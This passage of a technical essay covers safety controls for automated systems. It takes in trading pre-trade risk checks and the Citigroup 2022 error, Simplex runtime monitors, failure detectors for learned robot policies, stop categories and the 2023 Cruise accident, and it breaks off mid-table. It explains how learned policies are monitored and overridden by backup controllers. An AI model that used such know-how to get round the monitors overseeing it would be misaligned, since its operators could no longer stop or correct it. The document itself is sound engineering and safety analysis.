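A price collar depends on its reference price. If a share last traded at 100 and bad news cuts its value to 93, a 5% collar around that last price blocks every sensible offer to sell until the reference price changes. A wider collar avoids this but lets larger errors through.

### Checks in programmable hardware

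Trading firms often run these checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. An FPGA can make the comparisons in parallel and finishes them in a predictable time, which makes it easier to show that a check always meets its deadline.

NanoSpeed, a vendor of such systems, said its checks for the Chicago exchange CME took under 60 nanoseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA*. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* reports that the company claimed less than half a microsecond for checks on quantity, value and price for the London Stock Exchange. A later product took under 220 nanoseconds to check an order and deliver it to an exchange, according to A-Team Insight's *NanoSpeed Cuts Trading Latency with FPGA Based Nano-Gateway*.

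These are old figures from the vendor, and none of the articles describes an independent test. The benchmarking organisation STAC measured a much shorter time on a newer FPGA system, with a minimum of 13.9 nanoseconds between the last bit of market data arriving and the first bit of an order leaving. But that benchmark covers network input and output, not the time taken by risk checks.

Even so, the vendor's reported check times are short compared with a typical trading race, which lasts 5 to 10 microseconds. A 60-nanosecond check takes about 1% of that time, and a half-microsecond check takes 5 to 10%. A firm therefore loses little speed by checking every order, as long as the checks are simple enough to run in hardware.

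### Who must control the checks

Before 2011, some US brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity and send orders straight to the exchange without any checks. Traders called this naked access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended it with Rule 15c3-5. In the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the document that adopted the rule, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it takes two minutes for anyone to detect the fault, the exposure formula $E = r \times q \times T$ gives

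$$E = 1{,}000 \times \$6{,}000 \times 120 = \$720 \text{ million}$$

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires the checks to run before an order reaches the exchange. They must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with a wrong price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The rule covers a broker's own trading too, so a high-frequency firm that is registered as a broker and trades directly on an exchange has to run these checks on its own orders.

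The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", because a customer who could change a limit could also remove it. A broker may hand some of the checks on legal requirements to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to run them, but it remains responsible for any it hands over. It can't hand over the financial limits. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

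The rule leaves brokers to set the numerical limits. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in *Market Access* that some firms set unsuitable thresholds or relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. It also tells firms to make sure they reverse temporary changes to a limit. The rule was already in force in 2012, when a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders.

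The EU's rules are more specific about the checks. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires algorithmic trading firms to have every control in the table. The price collar must apply over a period as well as to each order, so that an algorithm can't push the price down in many small steps. The message limit must count cancellations as well as new orders. A firm that wants to cap its exposure and still be able to cancel its stale offers therefore needs a separate, lower limit on new orders.

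Article 15 places these duties on the trading firm. If a broker gives the firm direct access to an exchange, ESMA expects the broker to run a separate set of checks whose limits only the broker can change. The firm also can't rely on the exchange's limits alone, because the exchange mainly wants to protect its market and may accept an order that would bankrupt the firm. So one order may have to pass three price collars, each set by a different company for its own reasons.

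### Hard blocks, soft blocks and calibration

In 2024, ESMA and the national supervisors examined pre-trade controls across the EU to follow up on a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but how they set and governed them varied and was "not always robust". ESMA responded to these findings in a February 2026 briefing.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A trader can't override a hard block, get around it by splitting the order into smaller pieces, or change its settings without the risk and compliance departments. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can override it. ESMA suggests that an override should take some effort, such as entering the order again.

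A soft block of this kind doesn't work for individual orders from a high-frequency algorithm, because a trader would have to review the order before it was sent. Either the algorithm stops by itself at the lower threshold, or the warning reaches a person after the order has gone. Hard blocks therefore have to provide the protection before each order.

Article 15 allows a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. By then a market maker's price would be long out of date, so the exception is mainly useful for large, slow orders.

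ESMA expects the checks to cover every order, however small, including a market maker's standing offers. A firm may leave out a type of control that doesn't fit its strategy or that duplicates another, but it has to justify the omission in its annual assessment. For example, a market maker could argue that a repeated-execution throttle makes little sense for a strategy that executes repeatedly all day.

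Firms should base the limits on quantitative data, document their reasons and count how often each limit triggers. They have to test the controls before use and again after any incident that casts doubt on them. ESMA also wants firms to consider the full range of signals that an AI model could send to the trading algorithm. If a neural network normally signals orders of 100 to 1,000 shares but could signal one of 50,000 after unusual news, the firm has to account for the larger order when it sets its limits.

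Using a language model to set or apply the limits can make them less reliable. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a trading agent for prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that keeps its risk limits in ordinary code outside the model. The code caps exposure per trade, per event and in total, and rejects orders based on outdated signals. The paper cites earlier research in which risk instructions in a model's prompt proved unreliable. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, reports that some prototypes use language models to translate a written risk policy into executable limits. It warns that this makes a layer that should be deterministic less predictable. But the translation can happen before trading starts, so a person can review the resulting limits first.

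### When every order passes but the total doesn't

Suppose the market maker has a position limit of $50 million and already holds shares worth $49.95 million. It sends ten buy orders of $10,000, each far below the maximum order value. If all ten are filled, it will hold $50.05 million.

A cumulative check prevents this by counting open orders along with the position, as the safe set requires. If $P$ is the current position, $B$ the total of open buy orders and $q$ the value of the new order, the check lets the order through only if

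$$P + B + q \le P_{max}$$

The first five orders bring the total to exactly $50 million, and the check blocks the sixth. A similar check limits sales of shares the firm doesn't have.

The check has to store $P$ and $B$ and update them whenever something happens to an order:

- When the firm sends an order, the check adds its value to $B$. If it waited until the order was filled, all ten orders could leave before the first one counted.
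- When the exchange reports a trade, the value moves from $B$ to $P$, so the total stays the same.
- When the algorithm cancels an order, the check subtracts the value only after the exchange confirms, because another trader may accept the order first.

RTS 6 requires firms to include all orders in the limits "immediately". This is easy on one server, but a firm that trades on several exchanges usually has a server next to each. Every server has an up-to-date count of its own orders and an older count of the others'. If $n$ servers each send $r$ orders a second of value $q$, and the counts from the other servers are up to $\tau$ seconds old, the firm can exceed its limit by as much as

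$$(n-1) \times r \times q \times \tau$$

If four servers each send 1,000 orders a second, worth $10,000 each, a delay of 10 milliseconds allows an excess of $300,000, and a delay of one second allows $30 million. The delay can never be zero. Light takes 3.94 milliseconds to travel from New Jersey to Chicago, and in that time a server at one end can send orders worth $39,400 that the check at the other end can't yet include.

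The firm can subtract the possible excess from its limit in advance. It can also divide the limit into fixed shares of $12.5 million for each of the four servers, which makes the delay irrelevant. But then a busy server may have to stop trading while the others are still well below their limits.

ESMA asks for a similar running total when an algorithm splits a large order into small ones. The firm must check the original order, each small order and the sum of the small orders. If it checked only the small orders, an algorithm stuck in a loop could keep sending acceptable ones after it had bought everything it was asked to buy.

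### Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. One unit of the index was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the orders through the bank's systems:

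| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the system that runs the algorithms | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

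The hard blocks at order entry limited each order to $2 billion and 200 million shares. They worked as designed, but the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. No hard block applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a basket-level block since 2013, set at $4 billion on the day of the error. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the entire basket.

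A second hard block was missing. Orders sent straight to the market couldn't exceed 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but orders sent through the bank's algorithms had no such limit. Applying it to them would have stopped the whole basket too.

The soft blocks triggered, and the trader overrode them. A single window listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, counted 65 hard blocks among them. One of the soft warnings concerned the size of the whole basket, but a data feed was down, so the warning showed only that the value could not be found. The same missing data had distorted the figure the trader used to check the order, so that it showed minus 58 million.

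A final window then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Per-action review failed here even though the reviewer was a person with no microsecond deadline. A fixed check against $4 billion would have caught the error, but only if it had a correct value for the basket. A hard block that lets orders through when its data are missing would have been no better than the warning.

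The selling algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to spread its orders over the day. It sold about $1.7 million of shares a second for almost 14 minutes instead of selling everything at once. Further checks suspended orders during the sale, most of them because of the rate of messages. Another check suspended an order once the share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived, but it stopped only eight orders. Its threshold had been 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it because the pandemic had made markets volatile. They never reviewed the change. The FCA found that the old threshold would have stopped more orders.

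The trader noticed the error at 09:07 on a screen showing the desk's positions and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10. By then, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised it.

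Within two weeks, Citigroup added the two missing hard blocks, cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The new limit for a whole basket was $4 billion, still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A basket limit has to allow the desk's largest genuine trades, so it can't catch every error in a small trade.

The PRA also criticised the bank for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them, which could have exposed the gaps. It found that traders on another desk had changed a maximum-value control 985 times in about a year without the required approval. Because traders could change this limit so easily, it was not a hard block.

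An earlier case in the PRA's notice shows that blocking an order can also cause a loss. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff split the buy order in two and entered the first 2 million shares in the closing auction with no price limit. They didn't notice the rejected sell order until the auction was over. The purchase pushed the price up, the price fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The exchange's check worked correctly on each order, but it didn't account for the link between them.

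### What order checks miss

A fixed check cannot detect why a trader placed an order. Suppose a trader places forty buy orders of 500 shares each, just below the current price, to make demand look strong. The trader sells 2,000 shares to someone misled by those orders, then cancels all forty. Every order can satisfy the limits on price, size, message rate and position. The scheme is illegal because the trader never meant to buy, but no single order shows that.

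A limit on cancellations wouldn't solve this, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders when prices move. Regulators therefore don't rely on pre-trade controls to prevent manipulation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, states that different risks need different controls, and adds real-time alerts and post-trade checks. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to immediately send their surveillance staff reports of completed trades.

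The checks also don't account for positions held elsewhere. A hedge fund that uses three brokers, each with a limit of $50 million, can build up $150 million without breaching any broker's limit. Even if every broker knew its customer's full position, none would know what other funds hold. Suppose ten firms each own $40 million of the same share and have a limit of $50 million. If the same news leads them all to sell, $400 million of shares reach the market at once without any order breaching its firm's limit. An exchange can respond with price bands or a trading halt, but only once the price has started to move.

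## Detecting that a system is leaving its envelope

Hard limits check one command or order at a time. A runtime monitor tracks the whole system's behavior over time and determines whether the policy should stay in control. If it shouldn't, the monitor must switch to the fallback early enough for the fallback to work, but it can't switch so often that the system becomes useless.

### The Simplex architecture

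Many monitors for robots and aircraft follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- The high-performance controller does the work. It can be a learned policy that nobody has verified.
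- The high-assurance controller is the backup. It is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers can prove how it behaves.
- The decision module is a small program that chooses which of the two controls the machine.

In each cycle, they work together as follows:

1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. It checks whether the backup could still recover from that state. Engineers call the set of states from which a controller can recover its region of attraction.
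4. If the backup could recover, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, from a state that passed the check one cycle earlier.
5. Once the backup has brought the machine well inside the region, the decision module returns control.

Step 4 keeps the machine out of any state from which the backup can't recover, however bad the policy is. The proof depends on the backup, the decision module and the prediction, but not on the policy, so it still holds after the policy is retrained. A safety filter has the same advantage, but it corrects single actions and leaves the policy in control.

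### Why the switch must come before the limit

Suppose a delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of a planned path along a pavement. It is moving at $v = 1.0$ m/s and has turned $\theta = 45$ degrees away from the path. The backup needs $\tau = 0.2$ seconds to take effect and then turns the robot back at $\omega = 90$ degrees (1.57 radians) per second. Before the robot is parallel to the path again, it drifts a further

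$$v\tau\sin\theta + \frac{v}{\omega}(1-\cos\theta) = 0.14 + 0.19 = 0.33 \text{ m}$$

The decision module therefore has to switch before the robot is 0.67 metres from the path. At an angle of 30 degrees it can wait until 0.81 metres, but at 90 degrees it has to switch by 0.16 metres. A single threshold safe in all three cases would constantly interrupt the policy, so a good decision module takes the angle and speed into account.

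Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a robot with this 1-metre limit. The backup was a simple path-following rule with two settings, one that could recover from more states and one that returned to the path sooner. For each setting, they calculated in advance the states from which it could recover on paths of different curvature. This took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop, but the running robot only has to look up whether the predicted state is one of them.

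To imitate a faulty policy, they reversed its steering commands. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, it was enough to predict one cycle of 50 milliseconds ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. On the real robot, one cycle was far too short. These are the totals for three circular tracks, with each backup setting alone and with both together:

| How far ahead the module predicted | Takeovers by the backup | Times the robot broke the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
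|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay, so the real robot recovered more slowly than the proof assumed. Looking further ahead compensates for this, but the researchers found the right distance by trial and error. The proof alone would have allowed a lookahead that let the robot stray 11 metres.

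A neural network trained to imitate a human driver then steered the robot around an urban test track with a lookahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the backup took over briefly about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path.

Over 81,749 cycles on the real robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. This fits easily into a 50-millisecond cycle, but in a robot arm's servo loop, a decision that took 4.13 milliseconds would miss four deadlines in a row. That figure is the longest time observed rather than a proven upper bound. It was also almost 150 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues say they still need to find out why.

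### Auto GCAS

Some fighter aircraft have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the US Air Force to protect pilots who have passed out or become disoriented. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, and the backup is an automatic manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The system deliberately waits until almost the last moment to start the manoeuvre.

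The system continuously predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over when the predicted path would only just clear the ground, and returns control afterwards.

The delivery robot's formula gives a rough idea of the height this takes. Suppose the aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 250 m/s and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 125 metres during the roll. A 5 g pull-up then leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path, because 1 g cancels gravity. The aircraft follows an arc with a radius of about 1,590 metres and loses another 213 metres before it flies level. The system therefore has to act at least 338 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

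Taking over earlier would be safer in this dive, but it would interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose, who might then switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not impeding the mission above preventing collisions.

The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS on its F-16s in 2014 and by 2019 had credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. These figures include only successes, so they don't show how often the system acted needlessly or failed to prevent a crash.

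Auto GCAS can wait so long because the ground doesn't move and engineers know very well how an F-16 pulls up. A robot arm next to a worker has to switch earlier, because the monitor can't predict her movements nearly as well.

### Backups that stop too often

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a self-driving car. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which guards against obstacles that the car's neural network misses. In that design, a simple program groups laser-scanner points into objects. Its developers proved that it detects every obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. They used this result to derive a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so it can brake hard for a car parked in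 the next lane.

Bansal and colleagues let this safety program use the neural network's lane detection. It still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything farther away. They simulated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, with ten runs for each system and position:

| | Neural network alone | Perception Simplex | With lane detection |
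|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, obstacle in own lane | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues argue that this reliance is acceptable here because lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's outputs. If only obstacle detection fails, the safety program still has correct lane data and the old guarantee holds.

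In their car, however, one neural network produces both outputs from the same sensors, so glare could spoil both at once. The researchers place this case outside the guarantee but calculate its risk. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error causes a failure directly, $f_2$ the probability that an obstacle error does, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety program. When both errors occur, the probability of failure is $f_1$ with Perception Simplex and

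$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

with the new design. If the three values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability rises from 20% to 56%. It would be 92% without any safety program. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still and that no sensor fails.

A car can also drive safely and still end up unable to complete its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated trips with required checkpoints, forbidden regions and limited fuel. They inserted faulty commands, such as one that skipped a checkpoint. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, because it didn't track checkpoints, forbidden regions or remaining fuel.

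Their own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the trip. The monitor raised the share of completed trips from 44% to 73% over 108 runs and took 0.08 milliseconds per step. A monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the faults, but the share of completed trips stayed at 44% because it often detected them too late.

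### Unfamiliar inputs and signs of failure

The monitors so far mostly compare a predicted state with a limit. But the prediction may be wrong if the sensors are faulty or the surroundings have changed, and a policy can start to fail while every measured value is still normal. A monitor can therefore watch three things:

| | Robot arm | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | predicted distance to the worker | loss, position and open orders |
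| Assumptions behind the certificate | a dirty scanner lens, camera images unlike the training data | price feeds that disagree, price movements unlike the training data |
| The policy's own signs of failure | motions that keep changing direction | price forecasts that are suddenly much less accurate |

The easiest assumption to check is that the sensors are working. If a scanner normally sends a measurement every 40 milliseconds, a timer can trigger an alarm when none has arrived for 100 milliseconds. A program can also compare readings from two sensors that should agree.

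Recognising unfamiliar images is harder, because two pictures of the same scene can differ in every pixel. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, therefore look at the numbers, called features, that a vision-language-action model calculates in its last layer. They measure how far these features are from those in the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

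$z$ contains the current features, $\mu$ is their average in training, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they varied in training and how they were correlated. Suppose two uncorrelated features had standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in training. If both are now 0.5 above average, the first is half a standard deviation away and the second is five. $D$ is about 5, almost entirely because of the second feature.

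This method needs no examples of failures and adds little computation. But it can flag unfamiliar scenes that the arm would handle well, such as a bracket of a new colour, and it can miss failures in familiar scenes. Seligmann and colleagues combine the distance with a second detector that catches other kinds of failure. In simulated and real tasks, the combination often did better than methods that need much more computation.

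Another approach is to look for signs of failure in the policy's own outputs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel, which compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time. Inconsistency between chunks can be a sign of failure, but a policy that has learned several ways to do a task can also switch between them without failing, for example by taking the arm left around a post in one chunk and right in the next. Sentinel therefore compares many possible chunks instead of one, which takes more computation. A vision-language model also checks, more slowly, whether the robot is making progress.

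A method called SAFE instead trains a small network on the policy's internal calculations during successful and failed runs. The network gives each moment a failure score, and the monitor raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using conformal prediction. In a simple version, they collect 99 new successful runs, note the highest score in each, and use the 95th smallest of these values as the threshold. Another successful run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. SAFE refines this with a threshold that changes during the run.

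The 5% holds only if later runs resemble the 99. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), a change in the images or the wording of instructions can make SAFE's warnings late or absent. *SAFECAST* adds training runs with altered images, altered instructions or both. This made detection more reliable after such changes, and altering both helped more than altering either alone. A detector trained in simulation and then calibrated on a real robot also outperformed one trained at greater cost on real runs.

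Detectors of this kind can provide an earlier warning than a distance check, but like other learned checkers they can't replace it.

### False alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% per run would cause ten needless stops in a shift of 200 successful tasks. A monitor in the control loop needs a far lower rate per check because it checks so often. At 1,000 checks a second, or 3.6 million an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would stop the robot needlessly 3.6 times an hour, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. If the arm leaves its envelope once in 1,000 hours, its crew will see 3,600 false alarms for every real one and will probably stop taking alarms seriously.

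Engineers often use a persistence rule, which stops the robot only after several alarms in a row. Suppose the system runs 1,000 checks per second, one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, and the errors are independent. Three false alarms in a row then have a probability of one in a billion, so the robot stops needlessly about once in 280 hours. Waiting for the second and third alarms adds only 2 milliseconds to the reaction time.

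But successive errors are rarely independent. If a reflection corrupts a camera's readings for 0.2 seconds, about 200 checks in a row will be wrong, so a persistence rule has to wait at least that long to avoid a false alarm. In the earlier example of the worker walking towards the arm, another 0.2 seconds raises the protective separation distance from 1.05 to 1.57 metres. Designers can use different rules for different signals, so that a certified scanner stops the arm at once but a drop in the policy's performance triggers a response only after a second or two of evidence.

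Jäger and colleagues report that a false alarm lasting a single cycle triggered a takeover. The navigation software had recalculated the path, which made its curvature appear to jump. Requiring two alarms in a row would have prevented the takeover but added a delay of 50 milliseconds.

They also had to decide how much to smooth the curvature estimate, which the program gets by fitting a circle to the points around the robot's position on the path. With five points on each side, the estimate follows real bends accurately, but noise causes false alarms. Using 30 suppresses the noise but can underestimate a sharp bend, so the switch may come too late. They used 30 on the real robot.

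### *Harnessing Embodied Agents*

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues tested a monitor as part of their governance layer for robots. They ran 1,000 trials per method on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. Half of the trials contained an unauthorised request, such as entering a forbidden zone. The layer blocked 96.2% of these requests before they started, the same share as each of two existing kinds of filter that check only before execution.

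In the other half, something went wrong after the robot had started. The filters detected none of these violations because they don't monitor execution. Safety checks built into the individual skills detected 35.1%, and the new monitor detected 61.3%. Its results varied greatly by type:

| Violation | Detected |
|---|---|
| A step didn't have the expected result | 75.8% |
| Too fast | 73.5% |
| Too many retries | 69.7% |
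| Too much force | 68.8% |
| Forbidden zone | 50.3% |
| Person too close | 24.8% |

These figures don't show how well any sensor works. For each violation, the program decided at random whether the monitor noticed it. The researchers had set the probability of noticing in advance at 30, 50, 70 or 90%, depending on which of four types of environment the trial represented. These probabilities average 60%, so the result of 61.3% mostly reproduces the input. Qin and colleagues attribute the small difference to violations that lasted long enough for the monitor to have a second chance to notice them.

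The settings also explain the low figure for people. The monitor looked for people only where the probability was above 70%. Only the workspace shared with people met that threshold, and it made up a quarter of the trials, so the detection rate could hardly exceed 25%. Qin and colleagues call this a calibration problem. The design is also questionable, because the monitor ignored anyone who walked into a restricted robot area, where a person is least expected.

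They then set the same probability in every environment and varied it from 0 to 1:

| Set probability | Violations detected | Unsafe execution continued |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.5% | 63.1% |
| 0.4 | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.6 | 46.9% | 32.7% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 96.4% | 0% |

The jump between 0.6 and 0.8 occurs because the monitor starts checking for people. At 0.6 it can detect only five of the six types, and 60% of five-sixths is 50%, close to the measured 46.9%.

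Both columns improve as the probability rises, so the results don't show the trade-off that Qin and colleagues describe. By these figures alone, the best setting would always be 1.0. The main drawback of a more sensitive monitor is false alarms, which this test didn't measure. The experiment shows what happens after a detection or a miss, but a real monitor's detection rate has to be measured in tests with real sensors and people.

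### Real-time alerts in trading

In the EU, Article 16 of RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time for signs of disorderly trading whenever the firm is sending orders. The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", withdrawing from the market in an orderly way if necessary.

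Five seconds is reasonable for an alert that a person will read, but 500,000 to a million typical trading races could run back to back in that time. The faulty trading system in the earlier example creates up to $50 million of exposure in those five seconds. If the trader needs another 25 seconds to understand the alert and stop the algorithm, the exposure reaches $300 million. RTS 6 sets no specific time limit for the trader's response.

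A firm therefore needs automatic stops for fast faults, such as a loss or position that exceeds its limit. Alerts are more useful for patterns that need interpretation, like the forty buy orders that a trader never meant to fill. A monitor can detect that the orders are all on one side of the market and that the trader cancels them after selling, but a person has to judge whether this was manipulation or ordinary market making.

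False alarms also limit how useful these alerts are. Suppose a firm checks 500 shares once a second during a trading day of eight and a half hours, for a total of 15.3 million checks. At one false alarm per million checks, it gets about 15 a day, which a small team can investigate. At one per 10,000, it gets about 1,500 a day, and the team will close most of them unread.

The monitor also needs data that don't come from the algorithm it is watching. If the algorithm has stopped recording its trades correctly, its records will show a normal position. Many exchanges offer a separate feed of a firm's completed trades, called a drop copy. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own records with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, in real time where those parties supply the data in real time. If the algorithm's records show a position of $2 million and the drop copy shows $30 million,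 the monitor can raise the alarm even if the cause of the difference is unknown.

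## What happens when a system is suspended

Suspending a system reduces harm only if the fallback is safer than letting the system continue. For a robot arm it usually is, because the arm can stand still. But a humanoid robot falls over without power, a driverless car can stop in front of a fire engine, and a market maker that cancels its orders still owns the shares it has bought.

### Stopping a robot arm

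IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors at once, and the mechanical brakes stop the arm.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to brake the arm and cuts the power once it stands still.
- **Category 2** also brakes with the motors but leaves the power on, so that they hold the arm in position.

Category 0 works even if the control software has crashed, but most emergency stops use category 1 because it keeps the arm under control. Emergency-stop buttons may not use category 2, which suits short interruptions, such as a worker stepping into the scanner's field, because the arm can carry on as soon as she leaves. The motors still have power in a category 2 stop, so a separate circuit has to check that the arm stays still.

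Stopping a factory robot arm usually works because the arm stands on a fixed base, its brakes hold it up, and nobody depends on its next movement. The factory loses little beyond some output.

One exception is an arm that has pinned the worker's hand against the bench. The brakes lock the joints, so the arm keeps pressing. Suppose it presses with 150 N, the proposed pinching limit for the back of the hand, and the force drops by 50 N for every millimetre the arm retreats. Retreating 3 millimetres would free her, but that takes motor power and a controller that moves the arm in the right direction. Someone can also release the brakes manually, but the arm may then sink onto her hand under its own weight.

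The other exception is a held load. A gripper that needs compressed air to stay closed drops whatever it is holding when a stop cuts the supply. A 2-kilogram bracket that falls 1.2 metres lands at almost 5 m/s. Builders can prevent this by using a spring to hold the gripper shut, but the spring would also keep a caught finger trapped. The designer has to decide which accident is more likely in that cell.

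### Humanoid robots fall without power

A standing humanoid is roughly an upright pole that its motors keep balancing. Without them, a small lean $\theta_0$ grows approximately as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{l/g}}\right)$$

where $l$ is the height of the centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $l = 0.9$ metres, a lean of 2 degrees becomes about 27 degrees within one second. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a stiff pole, its head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s, 28 times the speed at which the arm may move near a person. A real robot's knees would probably buckle as well, which makes it harder to predict where the robot will land.

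The fallback therefore has to keep the motors running while the robot crouches or sits down, and then cut the power. This resembles a category 1 stop, but it works only if the balance controller and its sensors are still working. The Simplex architecture relies on a backup simple enough to verify, but a controller that keeps a two-legged robot upright while it sits down is not simple. If the balance sensor has failed, the remaining protection is to keep people out of falling range.

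Current standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks leave out machines that balance actively, according to the proposal for a new standard on the website of BSI, the British standards body. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, with several stages left before publication. Drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, an article by Novanta, a company in the working group. The standard is therefore unlikely to appear before mid-2028. A European adoption project started in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

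The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular applications. Until then, a factory that buys a humanoid has no dedicated international standard for what the robot should do when a monitor suspends it.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

A driverless car that suspends its trip has to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre to reach what engineers call a minimal-risk condition. It can stop in its lane, which is quick but leaves it in traffic, or pull over, which takes longer and requires working sensors and a clear path. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had its cars choose according to how much of the driving system still worked. After a collision, the choice also depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how hard it was.

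On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator contains an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed what the car did:

| Time after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.25 s | The car starts to brake and steers slightly right |
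| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

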